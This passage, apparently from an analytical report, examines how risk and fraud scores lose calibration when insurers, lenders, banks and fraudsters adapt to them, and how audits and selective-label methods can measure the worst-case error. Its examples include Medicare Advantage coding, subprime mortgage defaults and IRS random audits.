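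Brown and colleagues suggest using enrollment as a signal of mispricing instead. If people with a disease start moving from traditional Medicare to private plans, CMS could cut the payment for that disease. The cut could penalize a plan that attracted them with better care, but if they moved because the payment was too high, it would change the payment in the right direction.

The problem may matter more now that plans cover 55% of eligible people. CMS proposed to refit the formula on more recent data for 2027, but delayed the change. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* reports that CMS wanted to give insurers more time to adjust to the previous revision.

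### The estimate for 2026

MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that Medicare will pay plans $615 billion in 2026, 14% more than it would spend if the same people were in traditional Medicare.

| | Effect on payments | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Difference before selection and coding | −1% | −3 |
| Favorable selection | +11% | +57 |
| More intensive coding of diagnoses | +4% | +22 |
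| Total | +14% | +76 |

The first row compares payments to plans with traditional Medicare's spending on people with the same scores in the same counties. By this comparison alone, Medicare appears to pay plans slightly too little.

To estimate selection, MedPAC starts with people who spent at least two years in traditional Medicare before joining a plan. It compares their spending in the last year before joining with what their scores predicted. People whose spending is unusually low in one year tend to move back toward the average, so MedPAC estimates how much of the gap would have lasted. It does this by following people who stayed in traditional Medicare, matched on how far their spending had been from the prediction, when they died, and whether they also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Brown and colleagues did not make this adjustment when they compared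 spending.

For 2023, the latest year with data, the method implies that plan members would have cost 91% of what their scores predicted, so Medicare's predictions were about 10% too high (1 ÷ 0.91 = 1.10). That error would just pass CMS's 10% test, but across everyone in private plans it costs about $57 billion a year, or roughly $1,600 a member.

The gap has hardly changed since 2015, even though the share of people in plans has grown considerably. It is also much smaller than it would be if plans could pick their members freely. Brown and colleagues' figures imply that avoiding just the costliest tenth of people with a score of 2 would have produced an overpayment of roughly half the remaining members' true cost. An evaluator who assumed that senders could exclude exactly the worst tenth of each score band would have greatly overestimated the gap in Medicare.

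The main weakness of the estimate is that MedPAC can measure selection directly for only about a quarter of plan members. Another 39% moved from traditional Medicare but lack enough earlier records, and 35% joined a plan as soon as they became eligible. MedPAC assigns both groups the selection it measured among members who joined in the same year and resemble them in a few other ways. Outside evidence suggests this is more likely to understate selection than overstate it. One study found that about 11,000 people who joined plans at 65 had previously spent 13% less, adjusted for risk, than people who chose traditional Medicare.

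Insurers dispute the estimate. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) describes a study, supported by their trade association AHIP, which concluded that plans attract people who cost more than expected. The study covered about 10,000 people who joined around their 65th birthday, and the Schaeffer Center doubts that they represent the other 35 million members. A former vice chair of MedPAC co-wrote the Schaeffer Center paper, but its objection to the sample is sound and applies equally to the small study that supports MedPAC.

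MedPAC's estimate is also consistent with the costs that plans report. If neither selection nor coding affected payments, plans' bids would imply that they provide medical care for 28% less than traditional Medicare. After MedPAC adjusts for both, the implied saving is 18%, much closer to the 12% to 16% that recent studies have found.

### Selection without a strategy

MedPAC says the available data often make it impossible to separate the causes of the $57 billion, and it does not claim that plans caused it by seeking out profitable members. Some people use less care for reasons unrelated to their health, and they may mind a plan's restrictions less. Others differ in ways that diagnoses do not capture. A plan's benefits may also put off people whose scores are too low, whether or not the plan intended this.

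Brown and colleagues faced the same ambiguity. They found that plan members in poor health were less satisfied than healthy members and more likely to return to traditional Medicare. Health alone would not fully explain these differences. Plans may have treated sick members worse, or sick people may dislike having fewer doctors to choose from.

The gap costs the government the same amount whatever its cause, but the cause matters a great deal for predicting how plans will respond to a new formula. If members' own preferences produce most of the gap, it may persist when the formula changes, but if plans produce it by studying the formula, they will look for a new mispriced group after each revision. The $57 billion therefore measures how badly the score fits the people who join, and only the part that changes with the formula is evidence that plans are responding to it.

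### Recording more diagnoses

The $22 billion for coding comes from a form of feature manipulation. In 2022, Medicare would have paid a plan $8,010 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if the plan also recorded vascular disease. Traditional Medicare pays most doctors by the procedure, so they have little reason to record every illness. Plans can earn more by recording more illnesses, so they look for them through home assessments and searches of old medical charts. Some of the diagnoses they add are real illnesses that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have listed, and others are fraudulent.

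MedPAC (2023) bases its estimate of coding on four averages: the full risk scores in plans and in traditional Medicare, and the scores that demographic facts alone would give each group. In simplified form,

coding intensity = (plan score ÷ traditional score) ÷ (plan demographic score ÷ traditional demographic score) − 1.

If plan members' full scores are 8% higher on average and their demographic scores are 2% lower, coding intensity is 1.08 ÷ 0.98 − 1, or about 10%, which matches MedPAC's projection for 2026. By law, CMS must cut plans' scores by at least 5.9% to allow for coding, which leaves them about 4% too high.

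The method assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and institutional status are equally ill in both programs. It attributes any remaining difference to coding, even if plan members are truly sicker, as MedPAC (2026) acknowledges in a summary for a research conference. But laboratory results and medical records suggest that coding is responsible for much of the difference. Researchers who examined them found that diabetes was more common among plan members, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. Another study found that, in the data that determine payments, plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often.

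### What the V28 revision changed

CMS phased in a revised formula, V28, between 2024 and 2026. It dropped some diagnoses, such as angina, that plans recorded far more often than traditional Medicare did, and limited the payments for others. The old formula paid more for diabetes with complications, and the plans that coded most intensively reported acute complications twice as often as doctors in traditional Medicare. V28 pays the same extra amount for diabetes with or without complications.

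The revision worked largely as CMS intended. Using 2024 data, MedPAC estimates that plans' scores were about 18% too high under the old formula and 9% too high under V28, before the 5.9% cut. The reduction was usually largest for the insurers that had coded most intensively. But three insurers whose scores were all 14.5% to 14.9% too high under the old formula had scores 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% too high under V28.

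Plans have had little time to respond to the new formula, V28. MedPAC has only one year of V28 scores, and its projection for 2026 assumes that coding will keep growing by 0.7 percentage points a year, as it did under the old formula between 2023 and 2024. The projection does not model how plans might adapt to the new list of diagnoses, although coding grew faster as plans adapted to an earlier revision.

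A formula that is harder to manipulate may also be easier to select against. Paying one price for all diabetes removes the reward for recording complications. But it can put people with different expected costs in the same price group, like the two kinds of cancer patient in the example, and a plan could profit by attracting those who cost less. MedPAC's selection data end in 2023, just before V28 began, so they cannot show whether this has happened.

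### The dispute with CMS over coding

According to the USC Schaeffer Center, CMS officials applied MedPAC's method to 2022 and estimated that overpayments from coding would have been only 1.5% to 2.0% if V28 had been fully in force. MedPAC's figure for 2026 is 4%. Coding has probably grown since 2022, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Adding 0.7 points a year for four years to the officials' range gives roughly 4.3% to 4.8%. CMS and MedPAC agree that the overpayment was about 10% under the formula actually used in 2022.

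They disagree more about what to do. CMS may cut plans' scores by more than the legal minimum of 5.9%, but it never has. AHIP's *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* quotes the agency's conclusion that the minimum is "sufficient to reflect differences in coding patterns", and argues that CMS has rejected MedPAC's estimates. The agency's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the officials' own calculation, in which plans are still overpaid after the cut.

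For 2027, CMS proposed further limits on which diagnoses count. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* calculated from CMS's projections that the proposals would reduce the coding gap by 2.4 percentage points. MedPAC estimates that the gap is 4% for 2026, so plans' scores would probably still be too high on average.

MedPAC calculates that a cut of 9.3% would remove the average error in 2026, but it would not correct the error for each insurer. In 2024, about half of insurers, with 16% of members, coded so lightly that the existing cut already left them underpaid. At eight others, members' scores were more than 20% above those of similar people in traditional Medicare. A larger uniform cut would underpay the first group further and still leave the second overpaid.

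## Do scores fail when lenders and fraudsters adapt? Evidence from credit and payments

A lender that sells its loans gains when a borrower's predicted risk is too low, whereas a Medicare plan gains when a member's score is too high. For these lenders, the covariance between selection and true risk should therefore be positive. The most detailed evidence comes from American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with recent credit problems. As lenders came to sell most of these loans, a model fitted to earlier borrowers missed a growing share of defaults.

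### How loan sales changed the meaning of a credit score

In securitization, a lender sells its loans to investors, who bear the losses if borrowers default. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) shows that the share of new subprime mortgages sold this way grew from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

Investors could see each borrower's FICO score, a credit score based on past borrowing and repayment. Most FICO scores lie between 500 and 800, and safer borrowers have higher ones. Investors could also see the loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a share of the house's value. They could not see what a loan officer might learn by asking questions, such as that the borrower's job was insecure or that the appraiser had overvalued the house. Economists call the facts that a lender can prove to investors hard information, and the rest soft information.

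Suppose 100 mortgage applicants have the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio. Eighty have a 10% risk of default and the other 20 have a 50% risk. A lender that keeps its loans pays to find out who the risky 20 are and turns them away, so 10% of its loans default. A model fitted to those loans will correctly predict a 10% risk for borrowers with this score and ratio.

If the lender sells its loans, investors pay the same price for each of the 100 loans because they cannot verify what the lender has learned. The lender can now also profit from the 20 risky loans, so it stops paying to identify them. It makes all 100 loans, and 18 of them default, while the model still predicts 10%.

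In Rajan and colleagues' theory, investors understand that lenders have less incentive to check borrowers, so they pay less for every loan. The lower price does not restore that incentive, because a careful lender would get the same price as a careless one. The losses fall on people who rely on a model fitted to the old loans.

This is case selection, because the applicants and their records are unchanged and only the lender's choice among them is different. It is harder to allow for than the referral site's choice of gift-card orders because the old data contain none of the risky 20. Neither reweighting those data nor estimating a worst-case rate from them can produce a default rate of 18%.

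Rajan and colleagues found signs that lenders had stopped using soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new subprime loans in 1997, and 50% in 2006. Interest rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score. Each year, their spread shrank by about 7% of its average size for scores below 600, but only about 2.5% for higher scores, where soft information matters less.

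### Predicted and actual defaults

Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans issued from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans. The model predicted whether a borrower would default within two years, using the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and how much documentation the borrower had provided. They then tested it, unchanged, on loans issued from 2001 to 2006, when lenders sold about 70%.

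| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

(The predicted rates are the actual rates minus the average errors. The data end in May 2008, so they leave out some defaults on loans from late 2006.)

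The predicted rate fell after 2001 partly because borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 to 636 in 2006. Yet the 2006 loans defaulted at more than four times the predicted rate. The model also became worse at distinguishing borrowers by risk. By one measure of fit, it explained 7% of the variation in defaults among the loans used to build it, 3% among the 2001 loans and 1% among the 2006 loans.

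These figures come from the 2009 draft. The abstract of the published article (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) reports the same systematic underprediction but gives no error rates.

The errors were largest where soft information should matter most: for borrowers with low credit scores or high loan-to-value ratios. Among the 2006 loans, a credit score 70 points higher was associated with an error about a third smaller.

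Rajan and colleagues also compared borrowers by documentation. Some borrowers proved both their income and their assets, while "low-documentation" borrowers proved only their assets or neither. Lenders had more to learn from questioning the second group, so predictions for that group should have become worse if lenders asked fewer questions. The researchers refitted the model separately for each group every year, using all earlier loans.

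| Year of loan | Average error, low documentation (points) | Average error, full documentation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

The pattern from 2003 onward fits the theory. The two groups mostly lived in the same areas, so local job losses and falling house prices should have affected both, though not necessarily equally. The errors for 2001 and 2002 fit less well, because they are just as large for borrowers with full documentation.

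Default models can fail in any new year just because the economy changes, so Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before the rapid growth in loan sales. A model fitted to the preceding years had average errors of 0.91 and 0.97 percentage points, when actual default rates were 11.0% and 11.9%. Neither error was distinguishable from zero or varied systematically with the credit score. For full-documentation loans, the error was about zero in 1999 and 1.8 points in 2000.

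The placebo test shows that this kind of model could predict a year ahead when little had changed. But the test covers only two years, so it cannot show that loan sales caused the later errors rather than something else that changed after 2000.

### Refitting the model and allowing for house prices

A team that followed the first view would not have used a model from 2000 to price loans in 2006. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model to every loan issued before the year in question, the error fell by about two-fifths. They then added the change in average house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no lender could have known in advance.

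| Average error (points) | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted to all earlier loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted model with later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Even the refitted model had an advantage over a real lender, because its predictions for 2006 loans used two years of outcomes for loans issued in 2005, which nobody had in January 2006. A lender that waited for complete outcomes would have had to fit its model to loans issued in 2003 or earlier, so its error would probably have been larger than 15.1 points. The shop has the same problem when it waits for chargebacks, but its delay is 120 days instead of two years.

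After the adjustment for house prices, 59% of the refitted model's error remained for the 2005 loans and 40% for the 2006 loans. The remaining error was only a third and a quarter of the original model's error, respectively.

The remaining 5 or 6 points may overstate the effect of lenders' choices, because a state average doesn't show that prices fell much further in some towns, and because the model had learned about house prices mostly from years when they were rising. They may also understate it, because the refitted model had already learned from several years of loans that lenders had checked less carefully, so its predictions already included part of the effect.

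Earlier loans make it easier to separate the effect of house prices from other changes. The national house price index first fell below its level of two years earlier in August 2007, so loans issued up to 2004 had almost no exposure to a national fall in prices during their first two years. The original model still underpredicted defaults on those loans by 4 to 8 points, and adding house prices to the refitted model barely changed its errors for those years. This is fairly strong evidence that something other than house prices had changed. It is less certain how much of that change was lenders' neglect of soft information. In 2004 the refitted model's error was only 1.7 points larger for low-documentation loans than for full-documentation loans, though this gap would understate the effect if lenders were also checking full-documentation borrowers less.

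### Other reasons for the errors

The spread of interest rates at each credit score narrowed, which suggests that lenders weren't simply choosing to take more risk with the same information. Selling loans gives lenders cheaper funding, which can make it profitable to lend to riskier people and so raise defaults at the same score. But lenders who knew which borrowers were riskier should have charged them more, which would have widened the spread.

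Borrowers might also have manipulated their credit scores, a form of feature manipulation. Rajan and colleagues reasoned that a score raised by a temporary trick should drop soon after the borrower gets the loan. In a separate data set, such drops were more common among borrowers with high credit scores, where the model's errors were smaller, and no more common among low-documentation borrowers than among others. This makes manipulated credit scores an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out inflated house values, which make a loan look safer by lowering its loan-to-value ratio. A careful lender could have caught those too, so manipulation by appraisers and neglect by lenders may both have contributed to the model's errors.

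The most serious challenge is that default models also failed after the loan sales collapsed. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) used records of mortgages issued to borrowers of every kind from 2004 to 2016. Sales of loans through private securities, the kind that Rajan and colleagues studied, collapsed around 2008 and had not recovered. Yet both logistic regression and machine learning models fitted to one period could be very inaccurate in another.

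Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in what happens to borrowers after they get a loan. Two groups with the same credit scores and loan-to-value ratios will default at different rates if house prices then fall for only one of them. Fitting to a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forest, the machine learning method they tested.

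Their results show that drift alone can make a default model badly wrong, so a large error in 2006 does not prove that lenders changed their behavior. Drift explains less well why errors were larger where soft information was needed more. Rajan and colleagues report that the gap between low- and full-documentation loans remained after they controlled for house prices. Drift and changes in lender behavior probably both contributed to the error, but the data do not cleanly separate their effects.

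Other economists compared loans lenders sold with similar loans they kept. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, found that prime adjustable-rate mortgages, made to borrowers with good credit, became delinquent at a 30% higher rate if lenders had sold them privately. In the baseline estimates for subprime mortgages, privately sold loans became delinquent at a lower rate than retained ones. Krainer and Laderman (2011), in *Mortgage Loan Securitization and Relative Loan Performance*, found that privately sold adjustable-rate loans performed worse than retained ones, but privately sold fixed-rate loans did not.

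Elul's comparison of sold and kept subprime loans can show whether lenders chose the worse ones to sell, but the result does not count against the theory of Rajan and colleagues. In their basic model, the lender decides whether to check the borrower before it knows which loans it will sell. It neglects all of them, so the loans it keeps are as risky as the ones it sells. Finding no difference between the two groups therefore would not show that lenders were careful.

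### The dispute over a credit score of 620

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) looked for the effect of loan sales around a credit score of 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had warned against lending to people with scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that private investors adopted this advice as a rule of thumb and bought loans more readily at 620 and above. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so if lenders checked those with 621 less carefully, the easier sale might be the reason.

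They studied more than a million home purchase loans issued from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold. More than twice as many low-documentation loans had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often, by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points, compared with an average default rate of 5%. Around this cut-off, a slightly better score went with a higher risk. Full-documentation loans had a similar jump in numbers at a score of 600 but no significant difference in defaults, as we would expect if soft information mattered less for them.

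Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders checked applicants less carefully above 620 but dispute the reason. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give a basic review to applicants above 660, a comprehensive one to those between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one to those below 620. It would still buy loans below 620 if lenders had done the detailed review. Fannie Mae issued similar instructions, and both companies built the cut-offs into software that most lenders used, even for loans they meant to keep. Lenders could therefore have taken extra care below 620 because they were following these instructions.

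A cut-off like this can make sense for a lender that keeps every loan. Suppose a detailed review costs c for each dollar lent and catches a share s of the applicants who would default and repay nothing. For an applicant with default probability p, the review saves p × s on average, so it is worth doing when

p > c ÷ s.

If a review costs 1% of the loan and catches half of future defaulters, the lender should review every applicant whose risk of default is above 2%. The lender doesn't review applicants just below that cut-off, and 2% of their loans default. It reviews applicants just above the cut-off and rejects half of the future defaulters, so only about 1% of the loans it makes to them default. The default rate is therefore about twice as high just below the cut-off as just above it, even though the applicants are nearly identical and the lender has not sold any of the loans.

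To tell the two explanations apart, Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept. At both 620 and 660, the number of loans and the default rate jumped, but the share of loans sold did not. Keys and colleagues could not have seen this in their main data, because we can't infer the share sold from a doubling in the number of sold loans without also knowing how many loans lenders kept.

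Keys and colleagues anticipated the objection that lenders might use 620 for their own reasons. New Jersey and Georgia passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003, which made some loans harder to sell. The jumps at 620 shrank while the states enforced these laws strictly, and returned quickly after the states relaxed them. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, so they could have affected defaults without affecting sales. Bubb and Kaufman found no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold.

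Keys and colleagues later responded that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought in one market and private investors in another, and that combining the markets hid a jump in private sales. But Bubb and Kaufman found that 18% of the loans in their sample from 2003 to 2007 had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. The cut-off persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private buyers had left the market. It also appeared among loans too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, where, again, defaults jumped but the share sold did not.

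Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger argument. Their published version, *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014), concludes that the cut-offs cannot be used to measure how loan sales affected screening. That removes one piece of support for the theory of Rajan and colleagues, but not their main evidence, which comes from changes between years.

Both sides accept that lenders' use of the score changed which applicants got loans at each score, and that this changed how often borrowers with that score defaulted. For calibration, this matters more than the cause. The score affected which cases were selected, and in Bubb and Kaufman's account this can happen without an adversary. A modeler who smoothed the default rate across 620 would have overpredicted risk on one side of that score and underpredicted it on the other.

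### Banks that score their own loans

In the mortgage market, one firm built the score and others responded to it, but large banks can do both. The international banking rules known as Basel let them use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses. The lower the default probability a bank's model gives, the less capital the bank has to hold.

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that default rates on loans in Germany were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models had predicted. For a bank with €1 billion of such loans, that means another €5 million to €10 million in default.

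German banks moved to the new approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans made under it with others. According to an earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, loans made under the banks' own models had higher default and loss rates but counted as safer under the rules. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks priced in the extra risk even though it was missing from the figures that determined their capital.

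The same average error could arise honestly, if a bank fitted its model to good years or its borrowers had bad luck. The published article, *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (2022), reports that banks with more to gain from underreporting risk did more of it. This makes honest error less likely as a full explanation, because such errors would have no obvious reason to follow the size of the reward. Still, banks with more to gain may differ in other ways, such as in the borrowers they attract.

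A bank can choose loans whose risk its model underestimates, which is case selection. It can also adjust the model itself, which does not fit neatly into the usual types of response because the score changes while the loan and the borrower's record stay the same. None of the defenses against outside senders addresses this second possibility. If the bank sets the groups for multicalibration or picks the attackers for a test, it can leave out the cases where its model most underestimates risk.

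In a 2025 review of model-based capital rules, Behn and colleagues conclude that large banks often used their freedom in modeling to reduce their capital, and that they had less freedom when supervisors were more distant from them. Behn and colleagues favor simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets minimum capital as a share of a bank's total assets. That minimum does not depend on a risk score, so a bank cannot lower it by improving its scores on paper. But it treats safe and risky loans alike, which gives banks a reason to prefer the risky ones.

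### Fraud that moves between payment channels

In payments, it is easy to see how fraud could escape a score but much harder to measure how far the score has failed. Chip cards, for example, are hard to copy, which protects purchases in shops. The chip does much less to protect purchases made online or by phone, where a thief may need only the details printed on the card. Thieves who used to copy cards therefore have a reason to switch to remote purchases.

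Suppose a card issuer handles a million shop payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and 100,000 remote payments, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its model correctly predicts fraud rates of 0.1% and 0.5%. After chip cards are introduced, thieves move 600 of their frauds from shops to remote purchases.

| | Predicted fraud rate | Fraud rate after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Shop payments | 0.1% | 0.04% |
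| Remote payments | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The model now predicts less than half of the fraud in remote payments and more than twice the actual fraud in shops, but its prediction for the total is almost exactly right. The thieves have added bad cases in remote payments and removed them from shops. This counts as drift, even though they caused it on purpose, because they are reacting to the chip and not to the score. It would become a response to the score if they also learned which remote purchases score low and concentrated on those.

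Loss totals for each channel cannot establish that thieves have moved between channels. Suppose no thief changes tactics, but honest customers and thieves both double their remote purchases. Remote fraud losses double, while the fraud rate stays at 0.5% and the score remains calibrated. To distinguish this general growth from a move by thieves, an analyst needs the number or value of honest payments in each channel. To find out whether a particular score failed, the analyst also needs each payment's score at the time and its eventual outcome.

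Even a breakdown by score can miss fraud that falls outside the issuer's definition of a bad case. If thieves persuade customers to send money from their own accounts, the customers use their usual devices and passwords, and the payments may look like any others. A model trained to predict unauthorized payments could stay calibrated for that outcome while customers lost more money. An issuer that tracks only unauthorized payments could then mistake a change in the thieves' methods for a success of its model.

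## Can the worst-case rate be measured, and how should it be stated?

An issuer that tracks only unauthorized payments misses some fraud because its definition of a bad case excludes it. Operators also miss cases that fit their definition when they block a case and never learn the outcome, or accept it and nobody reports a problem. All four views need some of these missing outcomes. A team can't recalibrate on frauds it never sees, and an estimated worst-case rate is too low if the riskiest cases have no recorded outcome.

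### Outcomes that decisions hide

If the shop declines the 10,000 payments scored 9% instead of checking them, it no longer learns which were fraudulent. When the parcel thieves move 720 frauds into the low band, the shop still turns away 9,100 honest customers a month, but now stops 180 frauds instead of 900. It cannot see this change in its records of declined payments.

When earlier decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome, statisticians call the problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a bail judge, who never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnosis's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive test.

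The shop can also undercount fraud among accepted payments, because it counts a payment as honest if nobody disputes it. If victims report only two-thirds of the 90 frauds in the low band, the shop records a fraud rate of 0.07% instead of 0.1%.

Retraining a model only on outcomes from the cases it accepted can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that works like a lender whose applicants would all repay and don't change their behavior in response to the model. Nine in ten applicants belong to a group that the current model rejects. If the lender knew every outcome, retraining would lead it to accept everyone. When it knows outcomes only for the accepted tenth, retraining pushes the model as far toward favoring that tenth as its settings allow.

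Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that the lender set a plausible range for the repayment rate of rejected applicants and train against the worst case within it. The gap between one round of this retraining and retraining on complete data has an upper limit, which grows with the share of applicants rejected and the width of the range. In their lending experiments, the method did almost as well as retraining with every outcome known.

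The shop has an easier solution, since it could check 100 randomly chosen declined payments a month for $100. It would find about nine frauds before the thieves change tactics and about two afterward. A lender can't do this, because the only sure way to learn whether an applicant will repay is to make the loan.

### Guessing how rejected borrowers would have behaved

Lenders have long tried to estimate which rejected applicants would have defaulted, a practice called reject inference, but they can rarely check the results. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues could check them in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random, including many it would normally have refused. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the usual way.

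When a model was tested only on accepted applicants, the typical error in its estimated AUC was 0.12. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error to 0.01 by including the rejected applicants. They drew a random outcome for each one, using the default probability from an earlier score, calculated the AUC, and averaged the results over many repetitions. The typical error in the Brier score fell from 0.031 to 0.007.

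Using guessed outcomes to train the model helped much less. The best method raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817, while treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668.

The evaluation method works only if the earlier score was roughly right about the people it rejected. That is doubtful if brokers chose applicants using facts missing from the lender's data. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a milder version, in which staff overrode the score using a hidden feature. The estimates became less accurate but were still much better than those based on accepted applicants alone.

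The 1,967 random approvals give an estimated default rate of 66%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points, without any assumption about the earlier score. But this evidence was expensive, because around 1,300 of those loans went bad.

Disagreements between loan officers are a cheaper source of evidence about rejected applicants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that an applicant rejected by one officer might have got a loan from another. If applications are assigned to officers at random, the extra loans made by lenient officers show whether borderline applicants repay. According to the paper, the assumptions needed to determine a model's exact error are overly strong. The loans also provide no evidence about applicants whom every officer would refuse.

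### Uncertainty that more records cannot remove

Collecting more records in the same way does not solve the problem. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are known for only a quarter of cases, half of them good and half bad. One model predicts that every case is good and another that every case is bad, so each is wrong on half the known cases. If all the hidden cases are good, the first model is wrong 12.5% of the time overall and the second 87.5%. If they are all bad, the figures are reversed. More records of the same kind would not show which model is better.

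Mansouri therefore limits how far hidden outcomes may differ from recorded ones. Among cases with the same details, the odds that a hidden case is bad must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for a recorded case. Suppose a lender accepted 60% of the applicants with certain details, and 10% of those accepted defaulted. With Γ = 2, the default rate among the rejected 40% would have been between 5.3% and 18.2%, so the rate for the whole group would have been between 8.1% and 13.3%.

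Like the selection limit, Γ is an assumption that the lender cannot confirm from the records. The method also requires the lender to have accepted some applicants of every kind. A lender with a strict cut-off fails this condition because it rejects everyone on the wrong side, but it could meet the condition by approving a small random share of those applicants.

Mansouri also works out a rule for choosing which hidden outcomes to uncover. It favors cases where the probability of a bad outcome is most uncertain, where the outcome most affects the model's error, and where finding out is cheap. To test the rule, Mansouri hid the outcomes of loans whose repayment was known. Recovering about 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when the rule chose the loans, but only 16% when they were chosen at random. However, nobody had selected these loans to exploit the rule, and a sender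 who knew where the auditor would look could send bad cases elsewhere.

### Random audits of US tax returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits some returns at random to measure how much tax people fail to report. It sorts returns into groups by characteristics such as income and self-employment, and samples from each group. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, lists the approximate sample sizes.

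| Tax year | Returns in the sample |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006 | 12,800 |
| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 a year |
| 2015 | 14,200 |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

These audits find errors in returns that the IRS would otherwise have counted as correct. In 2014 and 2015, for example, about 65% of sole proprietors underreported their business income, by an average of $13,500.

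Tax examiners also miss much of the underreported tax. The IRS compares examiners who have audited similar returns and estimates what the best of them would have found on every return. This adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, which implies that the audits found only 52% of the lost tax. For people running their own businesses, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion.

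GAO explains that the adjustment is too low if every examiner overlooks the same kind of evasion, and too high if some examiners see evasion where there is none. In a pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the usual examiners did. Comparing the usual examiners with one another would not uncover evasion that only the specialists can recognize. This is a serious weakness when measuring an adversary, because the most skilled evaders are the most likely to get past every examiner in the sample.

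Random audits also don't separate fraud from honest mistakes. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud alone costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. The estimate includes undetected fraud, which helps explain why the upper figure is 2.6 times the lower one.

### How many audits a claim needs

An audit sample can support a claim about the worst case only if it is large enough. If a share p of payments is fraudulent, the chance that n random audits find no fraud is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

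p = 3 ÷ n.

An auditor who finds no fraud in n payments can say with 95% confidence that the fraud rate is below 3/n. To claim a rate below 1%, the auditor needs to check about 300 payments with no fraud found. A claim of below 0.1% requires about 3,000, and below 0.01% about 30,000.

The shop is unlikely to audit 3,000 payments without finding fraud. At its true rate of 0.1%, it should expect to find three frauds, and the chance of finding none is only 5%. Even if the true rate were 0.01%, the shop would find at least one about a quarter of the time. More realistically, it could audit 10,000 payments, find about 10 frauds and report that the rate is below 0.17%.

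Detecting a large change takes fewer audits. If the shop audits 1,000 random payments from the low band each month, at a cost of $1,000, it should find about one fraud a month before the parcel thieves change tactics and about nine afterward. If it investigates whenever it finds five or more, it will raise a false alarm in about one month in 250 and detect the thieves in 94% of the months in which they attack on this scale.

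These figures assume that checks catch every fraud they examine. If they catch only half, 3,000 clean audits support a claim of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and the shop would need 6,000 to support the original claim. The shop can estimate the share its checks catch by adding simulated fraudulent orders to the audit sample without telling the staff, though real frauds may be harder to catch than the test orders.

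### Auditing more where the harm is greater

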